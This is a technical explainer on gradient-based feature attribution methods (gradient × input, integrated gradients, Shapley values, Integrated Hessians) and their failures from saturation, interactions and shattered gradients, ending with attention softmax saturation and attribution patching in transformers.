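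Gradient × input can have the wrong sign near a peak built from ReLUs. The tent-shaped function 1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), for example, rises with slope 1 up to x = 1 and then falls with slope −1. At x = 1.01, gradient × input gives −1.01, although raising x from 0 to 1.01 raises the output by 0.99. A second-order term cannot correct the sign because the second derivative is 0 on both sides of the peak. At the peak itself, the function has no derivative, and software usually returns 0.

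### Slopes that depend on another feature

Exclusive or (XOR) outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A smooth function with these values is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂

The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ has partial derivatives 1 − 2x₂ and 1 − 2x₁, which are both zero at the centre, (½, ½). Changing only one feature from there leaves the output at ½. But moving both features to 0 lowers the output to 0, and moving one to 0 and the other to 1 raises it to 1. A step from the centre of a in x₁ and b in x₂ changes the output by exactly −2ab, so the output changes only when both features change.

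At the four corners the gradient is not zero, but the sign of each derivative depends on the other feature. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 where x₂ is 0 and −1 where x₂ is 1. Both derivatives average to zero over the corners, although the two features completely determine the output. Baehrens and colleagues ranked chemical substructures by such averages, so a substructure that causes mutations in some molecules and prevents them in others could have scored near zero. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation between corners, but the gradient at the centre is still zero.

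The mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, detects the dependence in both places. It measures how fast the slope for one feature changes with the other feature. It is −2 everywhere for XOR and zero for any sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, built an attribution method for pairs of features on this quantity. An integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time, to find how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, the resulting Integrated Hessians are

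Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The feature's main effect, Γᵢᵢ, is its integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with all other features. All the entries add up to the change in output from the baseline.

For XOR at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the slope for each feature falls from 1 to −1 along the line between them, so integrated gradients gives both features zero. It gives the same scores at (0, 0), where the input equals the baseline. Integrated Hessians distinguishes (1, 1) from (0, 0). At (1, 1) each interaction entry is −2 × ¼ = −½ and each main effect is ½, so the four entries add up to zero. This split is disputable, because each feature alone raises the output by 1 and the product term subtracts 2. The two interaction entries total only −1, and the other −1 is spread across the main effects, lowering each from 1 to ½.

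The integration matters in trained networks. The XOR network that Janizek and colleagues plot is saturated at all four corners, so its second derivatives are zero there and the interaction can be detected only partway along the path. In ReLU networks, second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows. The network needs no retraining, but the scores are then computed for a slightly different function.

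They tested the method on simulated data with 10 features and 20 pairwise interactions by removing the highest-ranked interactions and retraining the network. The error rose faster than with any other method except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which they estimated would take 1,000 hours on 1,000 inputs with 500 features. They also compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small language model, classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

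### Products and Euler's theorem

Multiplication makes gradient × input too large instead of too small. A language model's attention layers compute how strongly one position in the text draws on another by multiplying a query by a key, both of which are weighted sums of the model's activations. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers. An activation X = 3 has a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and the attention score is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180. The derivative, by the product rule, is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the true change.

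The factor of two comes from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number t multiplies its output by tᵏ, so that f(tx) = tᵏ·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t to 1 gives

x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ·∂f/∂xₙ = k·f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores with a baseline of zero. The attention score in the example is 20X², which has degree 2, so the sum is 2 × 180 = 360. ReLU networks without biases have degree 1, which is why their gradient × input scores add up to the output.

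The partial derivatives of a homogeneous function of degree k are homogeneous of degree k − 1. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this property to show that gradient × input equals integrated gradients in networks of degree 1. For degree k, the gradient at αx, with α between 0 and 1, is α^(k−1) times the gradient at x. The average gradient along the line from zero to x is therefore 1/k of the gradient at x, so integrated gradients equals gradient × input divided by k. In the attention example, this gives the correct value of 180. No single divisor works for a function that mixes degrees. For example, for x + x² at x = 1, gradient × input gives 3, but the finite effect is 2.

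The overcount arises because X supplies both factors. If two separate activations supplied the query and the key, gradient × input would give 180 to each, and removing either one would lower the score by 180. Overcounting can also push other features down a ranking. If another feature adds 250 to the same output directly, its finite effect is larger than X's, but gradient × input ranks X first because it gives X 360 and the other feature 250.

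Edin and colleagues divide the gradient by 2 at three kinds of product in the network: query times key, attention weight times value, and the gated multiplication in the feedforward layers. They call this an oversimplification because it assumes that both factors depend fully on the component under study. If only the query depends on it, the ordinary gradient already gives the correct value of 180, and the division reduces it to 90. The division still helps considerably. They scored attributions by how far the model's prediction fell after removing the highest-ranked tokens. Their full method also changes two other parts of backpropagation. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.09 when they left out the division. For Llama-3.2 1B, the corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.45.

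AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, gives half of a product's relevance to each factor (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). Halving makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows this with x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1). If a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, they get ¼ each and x₃ gets ½. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the ½. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) confirms the problem in small attention networks without softmax. When two networks computed the same function in a different order, the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79.

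### The smaller of two features

Integrated gradients can also miss a feature completely, even with exact integration. For example, min(x₁, x₂) is 1 at the point (1, 2), and setting either feature to its baseline value of 0 lowers the output to 0. But on the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input, x₁ is smaller than x₂ at every point after the baseline, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero. Gradient × input and integrated gradients therefore both give attributions of (1, 0).

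Completeness allows x₂ to score 0, because the scores of 1 and 0 add up to the change in output. Part (a) of the Sensitivity axiom also allows it, because that part applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature, and here they differ in two. Part (b) requires a score of zero for features that the function ignores, but it allows features that the function uses to score zero too. With a baseline of (1, 0), part (a) would apply, and integrated gradients would give x₂ a score of 1. No complete method can give both features their removal effects as scores, because those effects add up to 2 and the output changes by only 1.

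Shapley values divide the credit differently. They come from game theory, where they share a cost or a payoff among players. For attribution, start with every feature at its baseline, switch the features to their input values one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its recorded changes over all possible orders. As a formula, with n features and v(S) as the output when the features in the set S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values,

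φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

For the minimum, the first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same comparison at (1, 3) and call the choice between the results "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi also use this function, at (5, 1), but report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. This must be a mistake, because their own formula gives ½ each.

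If each feature is one dimension of a cube, Shapley values average over paths from the baseline to the input along the edges, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for a smooth function, splitting each feature into many small steps and computing Shapley values for the steps gives a result that approaches integrated gradients. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods agree on sums of one-feature functions and on plain products, and show that they can differ on x₁·x₂², maxima and minima. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), gradient × input, DeepLIFT and removal of single features also give the same scores when the model is linear and the baseline is zero.

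The table compares the scores for x₁ and x₂ on four functions, with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Function and input | Effect of removing each feature alone | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | ⅓, ⅔ | ½, ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 2) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| XOR at (1, 1) | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

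Shapley values fix the problem with the minimum, but they give both features of XOR a score of zero even though removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Any complete method that treats the features symmetrically does the same, because the two scores must be equal and add up to zero. Gradient × input happens to be right in this case, because XOR in this form is linear in each feature when the other is fixed.

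Further axioms can decide between the two complete methods. Demand monotonicity requires that if a function never decreases in a feature, raising that feature must not lower its score. Integrated gradients violates this for min(x₁, x₂). With x₁ at 1, raising x₂ from 0.5 to 2 increases the output from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the score of x₂ from 0.5 to 0. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity along with linearity, symmetry and some other axioms. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only method is integrated gradients. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores be proportional to the feature values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values give 170 and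 46. Both axioms sound reasonable, so choosing a method mostly means deciding which axiom to require.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and switching them from baseline to input one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients usually needs. The resulting mixtures of input and baseline may also be unlike anything in the training data.

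### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine what a user can learn from the scores of any complete and linear method. Their version of completeness allows the baseline to be a distribution of inputs, so the scores must add up to the model's output minus its average output over that distribution. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

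The user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value, and must choose between two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by the probability of choosing correctly under each candidate, in the worst case over all models that fit that candidate. They prove that the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the same total that tossing a coin gives.

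The proof assumes that the baseline gives positive probability to some of the feature's values outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes every function that follows a candidate behaviour inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of modest size can represent these functions if the candidate behaviours are piecewise linear.

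In the proof, if a model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity force that feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and a model outputs 1 at x = 2. If the model outputs 0 at the baseline, the score is 1, whether the output is rising or falling at x = 2. If it outputs 5 at the baseline, the score is −4, even if it behaves the same way around x = 2. The score and the model's behaviour near the input can therefore vary independently.

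In this example the score correctly describes the finite effect. The theorem concerns the mistake of using a baseline comparison to answer a question about local behaviour, which is the reverse of reading a small derivative as a small contribution. It does not show that integrated gradients misdescribes the move from the baseline, for which the minimum and XOR are stronger evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made the mistake the theorem concerns, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio.

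A worst case over all models is a strict standard, so they also looked at averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and under certain baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the derivative at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, for changes within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. Both tests used small changes, which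 favours the local methods, and the image tests treated single pixels as features.

An alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs. If a bound on the model's slope is known, random sampling can find any sufficiently large response with high probability. One calculation assumes ten features and a slope of at most 1. If a 5% change in the features can change the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time, without false alarms.

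*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. This seems to overstate how complicated the model must be, since the proof needs only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood. The paper's own impossibility results concern simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. Scoring two features as a pair would avoid dividing the credit for their minimum, but it would still give zero for XOR at (1, 1) if the score were the change in output from the baseline.

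Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that any method satisfying three axioms (completeness, linearity and zero attribution to unused features) equals gradient × input plus the attribution it assigns to the Taylor remainder. If small changes to the model cause only proportionately small changes in the scores, the size of this extra term is at most a constant times the number of features times the largest curvature. Methods that meet these conditions must therefore nearly agree on a nearly linear model, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive. At a peak, however, gradient × input is zero, so the extra term is the whole attribution. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it is weak for images.

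*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, and no ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete. This limit arises from the choice among models, whereas the problems with XOR and the minimum arise within a single known function.

Plain gradients are also subject to an impossibility theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient can reveal whether a model responds to a small enough change, but how small depends on the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone would allow. They prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable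 function, even if its slope is limited, because a tiny adjustment around the input can give the function any permitted gradient there without changing its predictions on the sample. Gradients are informative if both the slope and how fast it changes are limited. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited. Günther and colleagues suggest providing information about the model's stability with the explanation.

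## An image classifier whose score levels off

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They proposed integrated gradients in response to what they found, a year before their paper on the Sensitivity axiom.

Their main example is a photograph of a reflex camera, which GoogLeNet recognised with a softmax score of 0.9938. They scored each pixel by adding the absolute gradients of its three colour channels. Most of the highest-scoring pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network used that background, or the gradient was a poor guide to what it used. To find out which, they blacked out parts of the background to the left of and above the camera and ran the network again. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most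 of the large gradients in the altered image still lay off the camera.

This shows GoogLeNet did not need the pixels with the largest gradients. It is weaker evidence that the network needed the camera pixels, because the test did not change them. The map shows only relative sizes, and the softmax is nearly flat for such a confident prediction, so all the gradients may have been tiny, even the largest ones, at the background pixels.

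### Dimming thirty photographs

To see how common saturation was, Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random ImageNet photographs and multiplied every pixel by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The score levelled off for every image, and for most by about α = 0.2. This included images whose final score was well below 1, so the upper limit of the softmax cannot be the whole explanation.

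The logits and the activations inside the network levelled off as well. For each intermediate layer, Sundararajan and colleagues measured how far the activations for the dimmed image were from those for the original. In the deepest of these layers, with 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance was below 0.01 for every α above 0.6. Cosine distance ignores the overall size of the activations, and in a ReLU network without biases it would be zero at any brightness, but the Euclidean distance levelled off too.

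Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradients at the dimmed images interior gradients. For the reflex camera, the largest interior gradients lay on the camera when α was low. As α rose, the region above the camera gained importance and the average size of the gradients fell to nearly zero. The map at full brightness therefore describes the last, very small changes in the score. They speculate that the network first recognises distinctive features and then fine-tunes its prediction with weaker patterns. However, the network processes each dimmed image in a separate run, so the order in which features gain importance as α rises need not match the order of events within a single run.

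Saturation also appeared in an LSTM language model. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The plain gradient gave "more" a score of −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave it 0.6609. In a network that screens molecules for drug discovery, the score was flat only for α between 0.9 and 1.

The result for GoogLeNet was surprising because saturated units slow down training, so one might expect an accurate network to have few of them. Sundararajan and colleagues propose that the gradients of important features are large early in training and flatten only after the network has learned the features well, when the input is far from the decision boundary. This is plausible, but the dimming curves cannot test it because they come from a finished network. A test would require tracking the gradients of the same features through training.

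### What a level score can mean

A classifier should recognise a camera in dim light, so good training would produce some flatness in its score along the dimming path. For example, the function x₁/(x₁ + x₂) depends only on the ratio of two pixels. It equals ½ at (1, 1) and stays at ½ when we dim both pixels by the same factor. But its derivatives at (1, 1) are ¼ and −¼, so changing either pixel alone changes its value.

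At full brightness, the slope of the score along the dimming path equals the sum of all the gradient × input products, so this sum is near zero when the score is level there. The products may all be small, as in a saturated unit, or they may be large and cancel. The reflex camera seems to be a case of small gradients, since Sundararajan and colleagues averaged the gradients' absolute values, which cannot cancel. They took those gradients from the softmax score, though, so part of the shrinkage comes from the softmax itself.

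Very dark photographs are also rare in training data, so the steep rise at low α could partly reflect how the network treats unfamiliar images. Sundararajan and colleagues presume that the training set contained some dark images, and they note that the pixels highlighted at low α look sensible to a person. Because this is weak evidence of what the network uses, they also tested the rankings by removing pixels.

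### Removing pixels

In each of 150 random images, they blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels, about a tenth of the image, 100 at a time. The score fell further with the integrated gradients ranking than with the plain gradient ranking. The comparison somewhat favours integrated gradients, because that method also uses black as its baseline.

A second test used 100 images with hand-drawn boxes around the object, chosen because blacking out the box significantly lowered the score. On 82 of them, integrated gradients put a larger share of its attribution inside the box than the plain gradient did, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. This test comes closer to showing false negatives than the reflex camera example does, since the score apparently depended on something inside each box.

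The main weakness of such tests, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, is that the score may drop only because an image full of black dots or rectangles looks like nothing in the training set. This objection applies less to the reflex camera example because its score hardly moved, although a loss of real evidence and an effect of the black region could in principle offset each other.

Retraining the network on the altered images removes the mismatch with its training data, but introduces another error. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, removed 90% of the pixels from MNIST digits, starting with those that integrated gradients scored highest, and trained a new network on what was left. It reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% after random removal. The test makes integrated gradients look worse than chance at finding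 important pixels because pixels with negative scores survive the removal. In one example, the surviving pixels of a 7 form a 1, and a retrained network can learn to classify such shapes as the original digit. When Cai and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% instead, accuracy was 99.0%.

A method can also do well on a pixel test for the wrong reasons. Insertion tests add pixels to a blank or blurred image in order of attribution score and measure how fast the classifier's confidence rises. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) compared several versions of one attribution method on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. The unconstrained version had the best insertion score, but it also made the classifier predict the target class from an all-black image every time.

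### Flat stretches within integrated gradients

Integrated gradients should cope with a score that levels off, because it averages over both the steep and flat parts of the path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much each part contributes in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They split the path where the logit first reaches 90% of its total rise and computed integrated gradients separately for each part. Because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, the attributions from the second part must add up to only 10% of the change in the logit.

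They averaged the results over 2,500 ImageNet images, with a baseline of zero and 200 steps.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split (α) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Total absolute attribution, flat part ÷ steep part | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Cosine similarity of the two parts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The flat part contributed about two to two and a half times as much absolute attribution as the steep part, and the two parts produced rather different maps. This is possible because the flat part is longer, so its smaller gradients accumulate over more of the path, and because positive and negative gradients at different pixels can cancel in the total without cancelling in the individual pixels' scores.

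Both effects appear in the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 5·min(x₁, 0.2) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.2) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.2)

on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Over the first fifth of the line the slopes are 5 and 0, and the output rises from 0 to 1. After that the slopes are 1 and −1, and the output stays at 1. The steep part gives x₁ a score of 5 × 0.2 = 1. The flat part adds 0.8 to x₁ and −0.8 to x₂, an absolute total of 1.6, although its slopes are at most a fifth as large as the steepest one.

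Miglani and colleagues suggest discarding the flat part. They blacked out pixels once from highest score to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two curves. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the steep part alone, 0.249 with the full path and 0.157 with the flat part alone. The order was the same for the other two networks. The maps from the steep part also changed less with a little noise added to the image.

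This evidence comes from only three image classifiers, and gradients on a flat stretch are not always noise. In the two-feature function above, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.8 and x₂ a score of −0.8, and each score is exactly the effect of removing that feature. Discarding the flat part of the path changes the scores to 1 and 0, which is a false negative for x₂. Miglani and colleagues recommend looking at the output and the gradients along the path and comparing the attributions with and without the flat part, which seems wiser than always discarding it.

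### Integrated Decision Gradients

A cut-off treats every point before it equally. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, instead weight each gradient by how fast the output is rising at that point. If g(α) is the output along the line from the baseline to the input, their formula is

IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) · g′(α) dα

Where the output is flat, g′(α) is zero and the gradients contribute nothing. Most of the logit's rise can happen in a short stretch of the path, so the method also samples unevenly. It first runs the network at evenly spaced points, then places more of its gradient computations where the logit grows fastest. In one example, 31 of 50 samples fell in the first fifth of the path.

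Walker and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images with three convolutional networks, and it beat four other path methods in all twelve comparisons. On ResNet-101, its insertion score was 0.592, compared with 0.498 for integrated gradients and 0.535 for the steep part alone. The deletion score tracks the classifier's confidence as the top pixels are removed, so lower is better. The method scored 0.108, compared with 0.181 for integrated gradients and 0.148 for the steep part alone. Both changes helped in a separate comparison on the same network, where reweighting alone lowered the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.135 and adding the new sampling lowered it to 0.110.

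The weighted scores no longer measure contributions in units of the output. They add up to the integral of g′(α)², although Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps the completeness of integrated gradients when the output never falls along the path. For the saturated unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the total is 2, but the finite effect is 1. If the output falls along the path, the sign can also be wrong. The function −x at x = 1 gets a score of +1, because the slope and the weight are both −1. Pixel tests don't reveal errors in the total, since they use only the ranking. Because the method gives flat stretches no weight by design, it also gives x₂ a score of zero in the two-feature example.

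### Large gradients that carry little information

Saturation makes gradients too small. The opposite fault is a gradient that is large at one point and unrelated to the gradient a short distance away. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed this in networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer. They set the weights at random and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from point to point, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, with no relation between neighbouring values.

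The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from input to output on which every unit is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input turns on half the units in each layer and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other. Over L layers, the two inputs share 1/2ᴸ of their paths, which is about one in 17 million for 24 layers. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two gradients shrinks at this rate. The variance of the gradient stays at 1 at any depth, so gradients stay the same size as the network gets deeper but become less informative about nearby inputs.

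Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this considerably. With suitable normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. The analysis covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, so the figures are not estimates for a trained classifier.

If the slope at the input holds only over a tiny distance, gradient × input can give a high score to a pixel that has no large effect. Shattering therefore tends to produce false positives, and enough of them can push important pixels down the ranking. Sarpong and Commey list shattering separately from saturation and call it the stronger failure.

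The two faults also need different fixes. Detecting a saturated feature requires gradients from points far from the input, where the output still changes. For shattered gradients, averaging over nearby points is enough, because the noise in an average of n unrelated values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. SmoothGrad is therefore well suited to shattered gradients, although it hardly helped with the saturated unit.

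### Newer measurements

On convolutional networks, averaging gradients along a path still improves on using the gradient at the input alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared ten methods by subtracting each one's deletion score from its insertion score. On ImageNet with Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, gradient × input scored 0.138 and integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, scored 0.192. A path that seeks out steep gradients to avoid saturation scored 0.257, and one that gradually sharpens a blurred image scored 0.347. Their own method, which adds the image's coarse structure before its fine detail, scored 0.378. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to less noise from fine detail early in the path, so saturation is probably not the only problem with the straight path.

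Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to exchange information between them, are a harder case. Cai and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with Swin-T, a transformer. They removed 40% of the pixels and retrained only the last layer, to adapt the network to the altered images while leaving most of the original model in place. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent. With good attributions, accuracy should be high after removing the lowest-scored pixels and low after removing those with the largest absolute scores.

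| | ResNet-50, lowest removed | ResNet-50, largest removed | Swin-T, lowest removed | Swin-T, largest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Gradient × input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |

On Swin-T, removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked most relevant harmed performance less than removing random ones. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The straight-line path may contain a flat stretch so long that integrated gradients behaves like gradient × input, or the contributions of interacting features may cancel along the path, as they do for XOR.

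The SmoothGrad results are hard to reconcile with a long flat stretch as the only cause. SmoothGrad stays close to the original image, so it should not escape such a stretch, yet it was the best method in the table at finding the pixels that Swin-T needed. This looks more like noisy gradients. (Its poor result when removing the lowest-scored pixels is less telling, because that test uses signed scores, and the sign of a raw gradient does not show whether a pixel's present value raises the output compared with the baseline.)

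Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found a similar pattern on eight networks. They checked how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object, which happens about 60% of the time by chance. The rate for integrated gradients was 92% on ResNet-50 but between 62% and 66% on four transformers, including the standard ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad's rate was 97% on ResNet-50 and between 70% and 92% on the same four. The rate for integrated gradients was 90% on the other three networks, one of which combines convolution with attention and two of which use a simplified form of attention. These figures measure whether a map highlights the object, which is only a proxy for what the network uses.

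According to *DAVE* (2026), the noise arises because a vision transformer in effect applies a transformation to its input that itself depends on the input. The gradient therefore combines the transformation with a second term for how the transformation changes when the input changes slightly. *DAVE* discards the second term and averages the first over altered copies of the image.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that pixels chosen by integrated gradients did worse than random ones when tested on a different network. With a budget of 10% of the pixels, choices made for the transformer ViT-S/16 retained 28.1% of the target-class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 43.9% for a random map. For choices made for ConvNeXt-Tiny and tested on ViT-S/16, the figures were 40.8% and 51.6%. A second network may rely on different pixels, so this is weaker evidence about the first than Cai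 and colleagues' test.

The newer results confirm that gradient-based maps can miss what an image classifier uses, and that integrated gradients does not reliably fix this for transformers. They do not show that these transformers' scores level off as GoogLeNet's did, because accuracy after pixel removal and the position of the brightest pixel do not show how the score changes as the image dims. Dimming an image in steps and recording the logit and the size of the gradients at each step would test this directly.

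## Attention weights close to zero or one

Each attention head in a transformer copies information between positions in the text, using a softmax to set how much it copies from each position. The softmax flattens out as its outputs approach zero or one, so when one position has nearly all the weight, a small change in the inputs hardly alters the weights. A gradient-based attribution can then miss the components that caused the head to attend to that position.

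### Queries, keys and values

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three shorter lists for each position: a query, a key and a value. For its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including i. These products are the attention scores. (Most models also divide them by a constant.) The softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

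aⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

o = Σⱼ sⱼ·vⱼ

For example, in the indirect object identification task, a language model should continue "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads at the last position put most of their weight on the name that occurs only once and copy it to the output.

If the weights stay fixed, the head's output is linear in the values, so the derivative with respect to a value gives its exact effect on that output. Queries and keys affect the output only through the softmax. Let gₖ be the derivative of the model's output z with respect to the weight sₖ. The derivative with respect to a score is then, as Edin and colleagues show,

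∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σ over k ≠ j of sₖ·(gⱼ − gₖ)

This is close to zero if sⱼ is close to 0. It is also close to zero if sⱼ is close to 1, because every other weight must then be close to 0. (It can vanish at moderate weights too, if the positions carry the same information, as the next section explains.)

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures the finite effect of a component inside a language model. It needs two prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:", and a metric L, such as the negative log probability of "Spain". The model runs on the first prompt, called the clean prompt, but with one activation n replaced by its value on the second, the noise prompt. The effect is the change in the metric:

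I(n) = L(clean prompt with n set to its noise value) − L(clean prompt)

The noise value is the baseline here. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

Each effect takes a separate forward pass, and every component at every position has its own effect. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching avoids this cost by using a linear estimate:

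Î(n) = (n on the noise prompt − n on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken at the clean prompt

This is gradient × input with the noise value as the baseline and the sign reversed, because patching moves the activation towards the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components. Nanda introduced the method under this name in *Attribution Patching* and estimated that it is 30,000 times faster for GPT-2 XL, because patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four.

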